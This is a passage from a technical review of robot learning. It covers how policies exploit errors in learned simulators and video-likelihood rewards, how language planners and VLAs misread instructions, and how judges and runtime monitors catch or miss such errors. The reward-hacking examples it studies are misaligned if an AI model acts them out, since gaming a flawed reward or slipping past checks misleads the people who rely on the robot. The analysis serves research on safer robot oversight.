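The proof that this limit is tight uses a two-state example, which we can picture as a robot holding a cup. It earns 1 point for each step it holds the cup, and nothing after dropping it. With grip A the cup never slips, and with grip B it slips on 1% of steps. The simulator has the two grips the wrong way round. Its error is δ = 0.01, and for a tolerance of ε = 1 the formula gives

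H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps

At that horizon, grip A is really worth 11 points and grip B is worth 10. The simulator ranks B higher, so a robot trained in it chooses B and loses 1 point, about 9% of the reward it could have earned. At a horizon of 101 steps, grip A is worth 101 points and grip B is worth 50.5, so the same 1% error makes the robot lose half the reward it could have earned.

This is a useful warning about long tasks, but the formula would be hard to apply to a video model. The theorems assume a finite number of states, and δ is the worst error anywhere, including for strange actions that nobody has recorded. A simulator that turns failed grasps into successes could have a very large δ. At δ = 0.5, with the same tolerance, the safe horizon is 2.4 steps.

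### Paying less for doubtful successes

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the damage by lowering the reward when the simulated video looks unreliable. A separate network gives each stretch of eight frames a hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the horizon above). The training reward is then

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

R is the reward model's score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the network, the researchers generated video from recorded actions and compared it with the real camera footage. They measured how closely the objects, depth and motion matched, as well as image quality.

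They tested the network on 50 stretches of video, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. In about 94% of pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate stretch, the network gave the hallucinated one a higher score. Using image quality alone to pick out the hallucinated stretch worked in only 31% of pairs, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated stretches in this sample tended to look better than the accurate ones.

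The robot's starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. The table shows its success rate, in per cent, on three LIBERO task sets before and after 200 steps of training in the simulator, with α = 0.3.

| Task set | Before | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
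| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Most of the improvement came from practising in the simulator, even with its flaws. The penalty added 2.8 points on average but slightly lowered the result on the Goal tasks, although a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised that result to 66.2%. After training with the penalty, a real humanoid robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, compared with 29 after training without it and 27 before training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

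The clearest hint of exploitation comes from the Object tasks. Without the penalty, success rose to 54.2% after 120 training steps and then fell to 49.6% after 200, whereas with the penalty it stayed between 52% and 53%. One would expect this fall if the policy had begun to exploit the simulator, but the researchers did not count how many imagined successes were false.

The formula also shows why the penalty is mild. If the reward model gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then with α = 0.3 even a completely hallucinated success keeps a reward of 0.7. The training method, a version of GRPO, weakens the penalty further because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If one attempt out of eight is a hallucinated success and the other seven fail, training reinforces the false success as strongly as if it had scored 1. The penalty helps only when the group also contains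 a more reliable success.

### Video likelihood as the reward

In one intermediate design, a video model supplies the reward itself. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced VIPER, which first trains a model to predict videos of experts. A separate agent then acts, and its reward at each step is higher the more probable the model finds what the agent sees next:

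r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Here x_t is the image at step t. The agent learns to make its own video look like an expert's, so nobody has to write a reward for each task. VIPER worked on 28 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms.

Its developers warn that the agent may come to prefer situations in which the video model is least uncertain, even if they are poor ways to do the task. The reason becomes clear from the average of this reward over complete videos. If q is the distribution of videos that the agent produces and p is the expert model, then

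E_q[ ln p ] = −KL(q ‖ p) − entropy(q)

The first term rewards the agent for behaving like the experts, and the second rewards it for producing predictable video, whether or not the experts' video was predictable.

In an invented example, a video model is trained on videos of people stirring soup. The surface of the soup is hard to predict, so at each step ten next frames are equally likely. In 5% of the videos, the cook stops at the start and the picture stays still. An agent that stirs for 100 steps receives a total reward of 100 × ln 0.1, or about −230. An agent that stops at the start receives ln 0.05, or about −3, for the first step and 0 for every step after that. Maximising the reward therefore produces a robot that never stirs. A video policy that samples from the same model would stir in 95% of its attempts.

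The two robots learned from the same footage and use the same probabilities, but only one maximises. The still robot's behaviour also resembles the nearly motionless clips that EVA's smoothness reward came to favour when developers used it to train a video planner.

### How this compares with a video policy

| | What the optimisation raises | How strongly | What a person can see before the robot moves |
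|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on a reward | A formula, a learned reward or a judge's rating | Many updates, with no built-in limit | The proposed motor commands |
| Agent trained in a learned simulator | A rating of simulated video | The same | The commands, or a simulated clip of their effects |
| Agent rewarded by video likelihood | How expected its camera images are | The same | The proposed motor commands |
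| Basic video policy | No score after ordinary training | One sample per attempt | The predicted clip, if the design produces one |
| Video policy that picks the best of eight | A rating of predicted clips | At most about 1.2 nats per choice | The chosen clip |

As in the earlier mug example, a reward-trained agent can turn a rare action into a habit, while imitation leaves it about as rare as in the data. Because a reward-trained agent can depart from the data, it can also find good methods that nobody showed it. Chen and colleagues' robot first learned from one demonstration per task, then improved well beyond that by training in the simulator.

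A hand-written reward has the advantage that people can read it before training starts. An engineer who checked Popov and colleagues' formula could have noticed the wrong reference point. Nobody can inspect the preferences in thousands of hours of footage that way, and a reward network or a vision-language judge is not much easier to read.

After training, a person watching a reward-trained robot usually has less information about what it will do next than someone watching a predicted clip. The reward shows only what training encouraged, and a list of joint movements is hard to interpret.

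Developers can preview a reward-trained robot's proposed actions in a similar way, by running them through a learned simulator. The simulator the robot trained in would be a poor choice, because training may have favoured movements that succeed only there. A simulator trained on different data would be less likely to have the same errors.

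## The same failures in robots driven by language models

Language-planned robots and vision-language-action models (VLAs) also sometimes pursue the wrong goal. A language-planned robot writes out its steps, so a person can look for the mistake there before the robot moves, while a VLA goes straight from instruction to motion and leaves no written steps to check.

### Weighing usefulness against feasibility

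A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tackled this problem with SayCan, an early language-planned robot built at Google. SayCan has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description ℓ such as "pick up the sponge". It uses the selection rule described earlier: given an instruction *i* and the current state *s*, it picks the skill with the highest value of

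p(ℓ is the right next step | i) × p(the skill succeeds | s, ℓ)

The language model supplies the first probability, and a value function supplies the second. The value function is a network that the developers trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. After each skill, the robot adds the skill's description to the plan and scores all the skills again, until "done" gets the highest score.

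Multiplying the language model's score by the value function's score can favour an easy wrong step over a hard right one. In an invented example, someone asks for an apple, and the robot has reached a counter that has an orange but no apple. The language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.90 and "pick up the orange" 0.05. The value function gives them 0.02 and 0.90. The products are 0.018 and 0.045, so the robot picks up the orange.

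Still, the feasibility estimates helped. Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67% when the robot used only the language model's score. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility estimates. On long tasks, the usual mistake was to stop early, for example after bringing one of two requested objects. SayCan also struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Having the language model write a short explanation before choosing a skill helped with negation, though the evidence is only a few successful examples.

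A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result. The robot completed 74% of the tasks in the mock kitchen. In a real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks. The gap between planning and execution was widest when the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers. All 21 plans were correct, so a person reading them would have had no reason to object, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

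### Planners that write out their reasoning

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a more recent system from Google DeepMind. A vision-language model plans the task, searches the web if necessary and decides when each step is finished, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot's movements. If the task is to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the weather forecast and then send the VLA an instruction to pack the rain jacket.

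The VLA also generates text before it acts, such as "pick up the yellow tennis ball", followed by a rough description of the arm movement. In one run, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA then generated text about picking it up with the left hand instead, and the robot recovered.

Google DeepMind tested the system on eight long tasks, using either its specialised robotics planner or the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

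| Type of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | Robotics planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5 | 9 |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| VLA fails to complete the step | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 22 |

The specialised planner made far fewer planning errors. The VLA's failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, although both systems used the same VLA. The drop could be chance, or the better planner may have produced steps that were easier for the VLA to carry out.

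The VLA's written reasoning, like a predicted video, may or may not control what the arm does. The VLA made more progress on multi-step tasks with the reasoning turned on, which suggests that the text matters. A stricter test would change one line of the reasoning, for example by replacing "tennis ball" with "water bottle", and check whether the arm followed the change.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a successor, Gemini Robotics 2, with the same division of labour. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner can hand movement over to any VLA. SayCan had a feasibility estimate for every skill on its list, but a planner that works with any VLA needs another way to find out which steps are possible, because VLAs differ in what they can do.

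### Absent objects and impossible steps

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what language models do when a request doesn't match a robot's surroundings. They gave 12 models a list of the objects in a simulated home and asked them to turn a request into formal goals for a robot. In the hardest condition, the list included none of the objects the task required, so the right response was to produce no goals.

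Most models still mentioned objects that weren't in the scene. In one of the two simulated environments, these made up 36.8% of the objects GPT-4o mentioned, compared with 1.0% for ordinary requests. The figure was 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most resistant model. Written reasoning did not help here. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure was 36.0% with reasoning turned on and 18.4% with it off. Telling a model exactly which objects it had invented reduced the problem, but in three smaller models, between 17% and 38% of the objects mentioned were still absent from the scene.

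Models that avoided inventing objects could still set the wrong goal. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a room that had only a shower, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. When asked to pick up a cat, a model generated a statement that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. This substitution is explicit in the text, whereas a viewer has to notice when a video model adds a missing object to a clip.

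Those models are now old, but newer ones also write plans that a robot can't carry out. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, turn 100 recipes into steps for a simulated kitchen. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote error-free plans for only 17% of the recipes. Among the errors that stopped a plan, the most common was ignoring the limits of the robot's body, such as grabbing an egg while already holding a bowl, or slicing a lemon without first picking up a knife. A small share of the errors were references to absent objects.

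The simulator is stricter than many real systems, since a good controller might pick up the knife without a separate instruction. The errors that did not stop the plan are more worrying. In one example, the robot slices raw chicken on a board, then cuts salad vegetables on it without washing it. Each step looks reasonable and works, but the salad is contaminated. Delayed errors like this, which also include leaving the stove on, appeared in 56% of GPT-5.4's plans and 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

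One standard method of giving GPT-5.4 feedback from the simulator after each step cut blocking errors from 1.75 per plan to 0.06 but raised delayed errors from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator did not flag delayed errors, and replanning added more steps in which they could occur. Asking the model to predict the effects of each action before writing it down worked better. Blocking errors fell to 0.47 per plan and delayed errors to 0.34, and the share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%.

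### VLAs that do the usual task

A standard VLA doesn't write out a plan, so the only way to tell whether it uses the instruction is to change the instruction and watch the robot. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first reworded the instructions for ten open models, most of them VLAs. This lowered success rates less than most other changes, such as moving the camera. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

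Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT relies on its instructions by leaving them blank. It did about as well as before on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out one of several objects, and its success rate fell sharply only on the long tasks. They then kept the scenes but changed the object named in the instruction, and the success rate was close to zero. When told to pick up the butter, for example, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

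VLAs can depend heavily on language when one arrangement of objects serves several tasks, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that VLAs tend to ignore it completely. In the LangForce experiments described earlier, hiding the instruction in such scenes severely reduced performance. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction, π0 succeeded in 43.4% of the object-picking tasks but only 2.2% of the tasks that share one scene.

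The same experiment shows why robustness to wording can be misleading. One of the paper's methods for making π0 less sensitive to wording raised its success on the object-picking tasks to 96.2%, still with the generic command "do something". That command doesn't identify an object, so the robot must have inferred the usual target from the scene. This improves the benchmark score but doesn't help someone who wants a different object.

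*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary, finding that the instruction does influence a VLA's actions. It argues that LIBERO probably understates this effect because its instructions are short and formulaic and its scenes reveal the task. However, for every change of wording, it compared the VLA's actions with the original demonstration, which shows that the actions changed but not that they changed in the right way.

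Newer VLAs handle reworded instructions better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% success on LIBERO-Plus's 1,537 reworded tasks for a recent model, but cautions that this does not show that the model understands all language variations. A robot that always does the usual task can also pass such a test, because the reworded instruction still asks for that task. A test that changes the requested task is more revealing, and in the one described earlier, the video policy VPP2 did far better than any of five VLAs.

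### Do video policies do better?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They chose ten tasks that were not in the shared training data, including ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands, and ran each system 80 times on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings. DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, compared with 16.3% for the best VLA pretrained on other robot data. VLAs without that pretraining made less than 1% progress.

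The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Ye and colleagues think these models had overfitted to common behaviours such as picking things up. The scoring system gave some credit for grasping, so 16.3% may overstate how often the VLAs were attempting the right task. Ye and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The comparison has strengths, because all the systems trained on the same 500 hours of new robot data with similar amounts of computation, and the pretrained VLAs had also trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. But the same team built DreamZero, chose the tasks and ran the trials. Measuring partial progress may also overstate how useful DreamZero's lead is. On a different robot, with 20 new tasks and two attempts at each, DreamZero made 49% progress but fully succeeded in only nine of 40 attempts (22.5%).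 GR00T succeeded in five and π0.5 in three. On RoboLab-120, the simulated benchmark mentioned earlier, π0.5 scored slightly higher than DreamZero.

An outside comparison had more mixed results. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Huawei, tested several models on familiar simulated tasks under changed conditions. It used LIBERO-Plus, which has one arm, and a two-armed benchmark that the team built on RoboTwin 2.0. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of π0.5 and the best world action model (WAM) on each benchmark.

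| Condition | One arm: π0.5 | One arm: Cosmos-Policy | Two arms: π0.5 | Two arms: LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.9 | 98.5 | 78.4 | 92.1 |
| Reworded instruction | 85.6 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| Different lighting | 96.9 | 96.5 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| Noisy images | 89.7 | 92.7 | 64.9 | 80.9 |
| Moved camera | 75.4 | 75.8 | 45.6 | 28.9 |
| Different starting pose | 77.5 | 63.3 | 27.6 | 36.2 |
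| All changes | 85.7 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 74.2 |

The WAM clearly outperformed π0.5 with two arms but did slightly worse with one. The WAMs were weakest when the camera had been moved or the starting pose was unfamiliar. LingBot-VA did better than π0.5 from new poses, but another VLA, X-VLA, succeeded in 65.2% of those trials. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what a network learns from video is of limited help when the geometry of the scene changes.

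The WAMs were also slower, and even the fastest took 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to compute each action chunk. LingBot-VA, in the configuration that won the two-armed test, took 5.2 seconds compared with π0.5's 63 milliseconds, though a faster setting for real robots takes 480 milliseconds.

Predicting video gave no clear advantage with reworded instructions. LingBot-VA scored higher than π0.5, but rewording lowered its score by 4.8 points and π0.5's by only 4.0. On the one-armed tasks, Cosmos-Policy's score fell by 16.8 points and π0.5's by 11.3.

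These results don't directly contradict Ye and colleagues, because they tested new tasks in real rooms. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out, partly because retraining it for their benchmarks would have cost too much. Their comparison is also complicated by differences in training, because π0.5 had learned from a wide range of robot and web data, while Cosmos-Policy was a pretrained video generator trained directly on LIBERO's demonstrations. Coming close to π0.5 with so little robot data is impressive, but the extra data are still an advantage of π0.5 for a person choosing a robot today.

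### "Put the cup away without spilling"

Success rates don't show how easily a person could catch a mistake before it happens. In a hypothetical case, a mug of coffee sits on a counter, next to a laptop and below an open cupboard, and someone says "put the cup away without spilling".

A language-planned robot might produce this plan:

1. Check whether the cup is empty.
2. If it isn't, carry it upright to the sink and pour out the contents.
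3. Put the empty cup in the cupboard.
4. At no point move the cup over the laptop.

A reader of the plan can see how the planner interpreted "away" and that it allowed for a full mug, so someone who still wants the coffee can object. But the plan doesn't show how far the mug will tilt, whether the fingers will grip the handle firmly, or whether the mug will clear the edge of the shelf.

The conditions also have to reach the controller. If the planner passes on only "put the cup in the cupboard", the controller never receives the rule about the laptop. Even if the planner passes on the full wording, the LIBERO-Plus results suggest that the controller may not follow it. A VLA that picks up soup when instructed to pick up butter may well ignore a phrase like "keep it upright".

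If the same command goes directly to a VLA, the model outputs a short series of motor commands, which don't show whether "without spilling" had any effect. If the training data mostly showed empty cups going into cupboards, the robot might put the mug away with the coffee still in it. A VLA that writes out its reasoning could first generate "keep the cup level", but this would be reassuring only if the arm's movements depend on that line.

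A video policy could show the gripper closing on the handle, the mug's path past the laptop and its angle at the shelf. If the clip accurately predicts what the arm will do, a viewer may be able to see that the mug is about to hit the shelf. The clip won't show how much coffee is in an opaque mug. It may also show a clean result even if the real movement would cause a spill, because most training footage shows successful attempts. A short clip may end before the mug reaches the cupboard.

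The clip can't show why the robot acts as it does. If the mug stays level, the words "without spilling" may have had an effect, or the robot may carry every mug that way. The clip also shows only one course of events, so viewers can't tell from it what the robot would do if the mug turned out to be full or someone bumped its arm.

Formal logic makes the difference clearer. The command combines something that must happen with something that must never happen:

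F(cup in cupboard) ∧ G(not spilled)

F means "at some point", G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and". The goals in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests use a related notation. When asked to shelve some books without bumping into a printer, one model wrote a goal that prohibited the robot from touching the printer. The room had no printer, but the example shows that text can express a prohibition.

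A clip can satisfy this formula without stating it. The same clip also satisfies "never move the cup quickly" and "never touch the laptop", so a viewer can't tell from it which rules the robot is following. The formula doesn't determine how the robot moves, since countless arm movements satisfy it, including some that knock the laptop to the floor.

For long tasks, a person may eventually be able to check both a written plan and a predicted clip. DreamZero's visual memory covers only about six seconds, and Ye and colleagues expect such tasks to require either a separate planner or a much longer memory. With a separate planner, a person could read "keep the cup upright" in the plan and then check the cup's angle in the clip. The two would sometimes disagree, for example if the plan said to empty the cup first and the clip showed it going straight into the cupboard. That would be a good reason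 to stop the robot, even before anyone knew which was wrong.

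## Checks before and during execution

Developers can check a video policy for mistakes at several points. Before the robot moves, they can compare the predicted clip with the instruction, check whether the arm can physically make the decoded movements, or have a second model predict the result. Once the robot is moving, they can compare the camera image with the clip. Each check catches only some errors. For instance, a clip of NEO lifting the tissue box can pass every test of physics and still show the wrong task.

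### Reviewing the clip

A person or a vision-language judge can read the instruction, watch the predicted clip, and stop the robot if the clip shows the wrong object, the wrong action or something impossible. This is the most direct way to catch a misread instruction. It can't catch problems the frames don't show, such as the wrong grip force, and it helps little if the arm doesn't follow the clip, which may happen in some WAMs.

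Small physical errors are also hard to see. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for safe robot manipulation, compared automatic safety labels with people's judgements of 240 rendered videos. The two agreed closely, but the paper treats the human labels only as a visual consistency check, because people may miss brief contacts or small clearance violations on video.

The best-of-eight tissue trial comes closest to testing clip review on a robot, but NEO always acted on one of the clips. 1X's human reviewers could reject a clip outright, but the company used their verdicts to compare versions of the planner, and the robot did not wait for them.

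Automatic judges would be faster than people, but their accuracy varies. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, and agreed with the human label on 78. Generated video seems harder to judge. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified the outcome of 81.6% of simulated attempts from the true video. Its verdicts matched the true outcome only 64.5% and 66.4% of the time when it was given two world models' predictions of the same attempts. That drop combines the judge's errors with the video models' errors, and both would affect a robot that relied on the verdicts.

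Judges can also report faults that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) tested them on 914 clips that people had annotated for faults, drawn from five generators. Standard judges passed only 17% of the faultless clips on average. The RoboGaze system uses a specialised evaluator for each kind of fault and a critic to verify their findings, which raised the figure to 85%.

Giving a judge more information does not always help. *MiraBench* does not show its judge a recording of the real attempt because, when shown one, the judge focused on whether the arm's pose matched the recording. It marked down clips in which the arm completed the task by a different route.

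### How many misread clips get through

An invented example shows what such error rates mean for a robot. Out of 100 clips, 20 show a misread instruction. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the 80 good clips, so it passes 2 misread clips and 76 good ones. The robot acts on 78 clips, of which 2.6% are misread. In general,

share misread = m(1 − c) / [ m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − r) ]

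Here *m* is the share of misread clips before review, *c* is the share of misread clips the judge catches, and *r* is the share of good clips it wrongly rejects.

The result depends heavily on whether the judge and the planner make the same mistakes. If they do, and the judge catches only half the misread clips, it passes 10 of them, and 11.6% of the clips the robot acts on are misread. A robot that carries out 20 commands a day would then act on more than two misread commands a day, compared with about one every two days with the better judge.

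The planner and the judge could easily share a blind spot. Suppose 1X used the same vision-language model to expand its captions and to judge its clips, and the model described any hand on a tissue box as "pulling a tissue". The planner would learn the mistake from the captions, and the judge would approve clips that repeated it.

Results for particular requests can also be much worse than the average. In the earlier tissue example, 83% of the planner's clips showed the robot lifting the box. If the better judge reviewed only clips for that request, 34% of the clips it passed would still be based on a misreading. Generating a new clip after each rejection would not lower this figure, because each new clip comes from the same distribution.

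False alarms matter too, because they make the robot wait. A judge that caught 90% of misread clips but passed only 17% of good ones would let through about 16 of the original 100, and 13% of those would be misread. The robot would need to generate more than six clips for each one that passed. At NEO's 11 seconds per clip, generating them one at a time would take over a minute.

### Rejecting implausible movements

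1X also discards clips if NEO's body could not perform the decoded movements. The company does not name the metrics it uses or say how many clips fail. It ran its 30-trial comparisons of planner versions without filtering at run time, so the results don't show how well the filter works.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in more detail. Its system, WISE, samples four candidates from a WAM, each pairing actions with predicted video, and chooses the one with the highest total of three scores. One score checks only the actions, comparing the commanded positions and the speed, acceleration and jerk they imply with the robot's limits. For each limit, WISE finds the worst violation δ and converts it to a score of exp(−δ/τ), where τ is a tolerance. A movement within the limit scores 1, and one that exceeds it by τ scores about 0.37.

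This score can detect an arm that jumps between frames or moves faster than its motors allow, but not a smooth movement towards the wrong object. A motionless robot gets the maximum score, as it did under EVA's smoothness reward. In 50 simulated episodes on RoboLab, the robot succeeded five times when it chose by this score alone and three times when it ran a single sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

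WISE also checks whether the actions match the video. An inverse dynamics model infers the movement shown in the predicted frames, and the more that movement differs from the actions the WAM proposed, the lower the score. In one episode, the predicted video showed a banana staying close to the gripper, but the actions generated with it pushed the real banana away. The check would be useless in a system like NEO's, where the actions come from the inverse dynamics model and so always agree with it.

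The third score comes from a separate reward model, which estimates how much progress the last predicted frame shows towards the instruction. It is the only one of the three that could catch a misread instruction. It also had the most influence on the choice, since removing it changed nearly half of the selections. With all three scores, WISE succeeded in 12 of the 50 RoboLab episodes. On LIBERO, with 2,000 episodes, success rose from 75.1% to 78.3%. Each episode took about three and a half times as long, and none of the trials used a real robot.

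Ahmed and colleagues point out that agreement between the actions and the video shows only that the prediction is consistent with itself. The actions and the video can describe the same movement and both be wrong about what it will do to the banana.

### Marking doubtful parts of a video

Another approach is to estimate where the video model's prediction is likely to be wrong. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) add a small network that takes the model's internal features as input. For each small part of the compressed video, the network estimates the probability *q* that the prediction is within a chosen distance of what the camera will record.

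In one version, the network trains on the Brier score, (q − y)², where *y* is 1 if that part of the video turned out to be accurate and 0 if it did not. If the true probability of accuracy is *p*, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected loss is lowest when q = p, so the network does best by reporting the true probability. The system then converts the estimates into a heatmap over the video, with doubtful areas in red.

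The heatmap can pick out invented objects. It turned red where a carrot appeared in the robot's gripper in one clip, and where a green object appeared as the robot reached for a pot in another. But across the test videos, the link between low confidence and large error was only weak to moderate, with correlations of −0.373 and −0.172 for two versions of the method. The heatmap also marks areas hidden behind the arm, which are uncertain but often harmless, so a robot that stopped at every red patch would probably stop far too often.

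Mei and colleagues tested the method on 50 recordings of a real WidowX arm in unfamiliar conditions, such as new backgrounds, different lighting and a gripper with a towel attached. The confidence estimates remained useful, although the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training. The heatmap played no part in controlling the arm, so the experiment did not test a safety system built on the estimates.

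The video model predicts the outcome of given actions, and the confidence score measures how accurate that prediction is. If the actions lift a tissue box and the video shows the box going up, the score should be high, even if the person asked for something else.

### Trying the actions in a learned simulator

A robot can also test its planned actions in a learned simulator before using them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *τ0-WM*, do this with a system that runs on several real robots. It works as follows:

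1. The policy proposes four action chunks.
2. The system adds noise to each chunk and measures how well the policy's own network can remove it. A small error means that the chunk is typical of what the policy has learned to do with this scene and instruction.
3. If the most typical chunk scores above a threshold, the robot carries it out.
4. Otherwise, the simulator predicts a video and a progress score for each of the four chunks.
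5. The policy receives the most promising predicted future as an extra input and generates a new chunk, which the robot carries out.

The test used two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and putting a pen in a box, with 20 attempts at each and no retries. The robot succeeded in 17 of the 40 attempts without selection, 20 when it always ran the most typical chunk, and 24 with the full procedure. The increase from 17 to 24 is encouraging but could still be chance. With classifier-free guidance, which can strengthen the instruction's influence, in place of selection, the robot succeeded in only 8 attempts.

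The test in step 2 can catch an erratic movement, but it may favour a misreading of the instruction. In the earlier tissue example, lifting the box was by far the most common behaviour, so a box-lifting chunk would look typical and the robot would carry it out without running the simulator.

The simulator's progress score does consider the instruction, so it has a better chance of detecting when the robot is doing the wrong task. To counter the bias towards success, Zhou and colleagues trained the simulator on failures and recoveries, with negative scores for failed segments. But the system values each chunk by the highest progress predicted at any point within it, so a movement that picks up the pen and then drops it could score as well as one that keeps hold of it. The simulator also shares its basic design and training data with the policy, so both may miss the same errors.

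This kind of check depends on the world model correctly showing what the proposed actions would do. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WorldEcho, a benchmark of 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks. The sequences include expert demonstrations, slightly altered demonstrations, demonstrations replayed from a different starting point, a learned policy's own actions, and samples from the wider range of movements the robot can make. The benchmark runs each sequence in the RoboTwin simulator to find where the grippers would really go, then compares those paths with the ones in the generated videos.

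All six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on the unusual actions. The gap between the predicted and true gripper paths grew by roughly 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of videos with visual failures, such as a blurred or vanishing arm, rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. Some videos looked normal but showed the arm making a different movement from the one it was given. These errors are more dangerous for a check, because a judge watching the video would find nothing wrong.

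The benchmark measures the gripper's path and picture quality, but not whether the cup tips over, and it uses another simulator as its reference. *WorldOracle* (2026) instead compares seven learned simulators with real robot attempts, including failed ones. It checks physical consequences as well as motion, and finds that the models fail in different ways.

WorldEcho's results suggest that systems like τ0-WM, which run the simulator only when every proposed chunk looks atypical, may be using it on the chunks it predicts least accurately. Chen and colleagues did not test τ0-WM, and its training on failures should help. When they trained their six models on a wider range of actions, path errors fell in all six.

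### When all the candidates are bad

Choosing among several candidates helps only if some are better than others. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this with Cosmos Policy, a WAM that scores its own candidates. They replayed eight candidates from each of 263 situations in simulated household tasks. In 82% of the situations, all eight led to the same outcome. Choosing by the WAM's own score succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

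The robot ran only the first 16 steps of each candidate before returning to its usual policy, which limits how much one choice can matter in this experiment. The researchers also found a simulator bug that silently replaced some camera images with a scrambled mosaic. The bug occurred much more often when the system was generating and comparing candidates than in the ordinary benchmark. Anyone who tested a check without noticing the bug might have blamed the check for the resulting failures.

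WISE and τ0-WM always carry out some action, even if every candidate scores badly. This makes sense for raising the success rate, because a poor attempt may still work and standing still will not. For a safety check, however, having no option to stop is a serious omission. If all four clips show the robot lifting the box, it should stop and ask. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the system could sample again or replan sooner when scores are low, but they have not tested this.

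### Comparing the camera with the prediction

Once the robot starts moving, its camera shows whether events are following the prediction. Replanning whenever the real and predicted images differ too much works poorly. A change in lighting can alter most of the image without affecting the task, and a mug that has turned slightly in the gripper may change very few pixels but ruin the next movement.

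*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to make the decision instead. The WAM plans up to 64 actions and predicts the video that should accompany them. As the robot acts, the checking network receives the latest camera image, the predicted frames around that moment, the upcoming actions and the instruction. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the robot continues if the score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the WAM makes a new plan. The system keeps the earlier predictions in memory, so each check takes only 0.015 seconds.

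In simulated tasks with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded 88.2% of the time with this network and 87.4% when it replanned every 64 actions. With a plain pixel comparison instead of the network, it succeeded 85.1% of the time, less often than with no check. The network helped more on a real two-armed robot, a Unitree G1D, in six tasks such as stacking bowls and clearing a table.

| When the robot replans | Success rate | Plans per attempt | Time per attempt |
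|---|---|---|---|
| Every 16 actions | 65.83% | 25.44 | 84.42 s |
| Every 64 actions | 61.67% | 6.38 | 38.77 s |
| When the network's score falls below 0.5 | 75.00% | 6.60 | 41.10 s |

The improvement over replanning every 64 actions required almost no extra planning. In one attempt at moving blocks, the robot completed its first plan, abandoned the second after 16 actions when the score fell, and finished the task with a third. Without the check, it kept following the second plan and failed.

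Replanning frequently instead of using the checking network can lower the success rate. On the five hardest simulated tasks, again in randomised scenes, the same WAM succeeded 67.4% of the time when it replanned every 16 actions and 74.0% when it replanned every 64. With the checking network, it succeeded 76.4% of the time.

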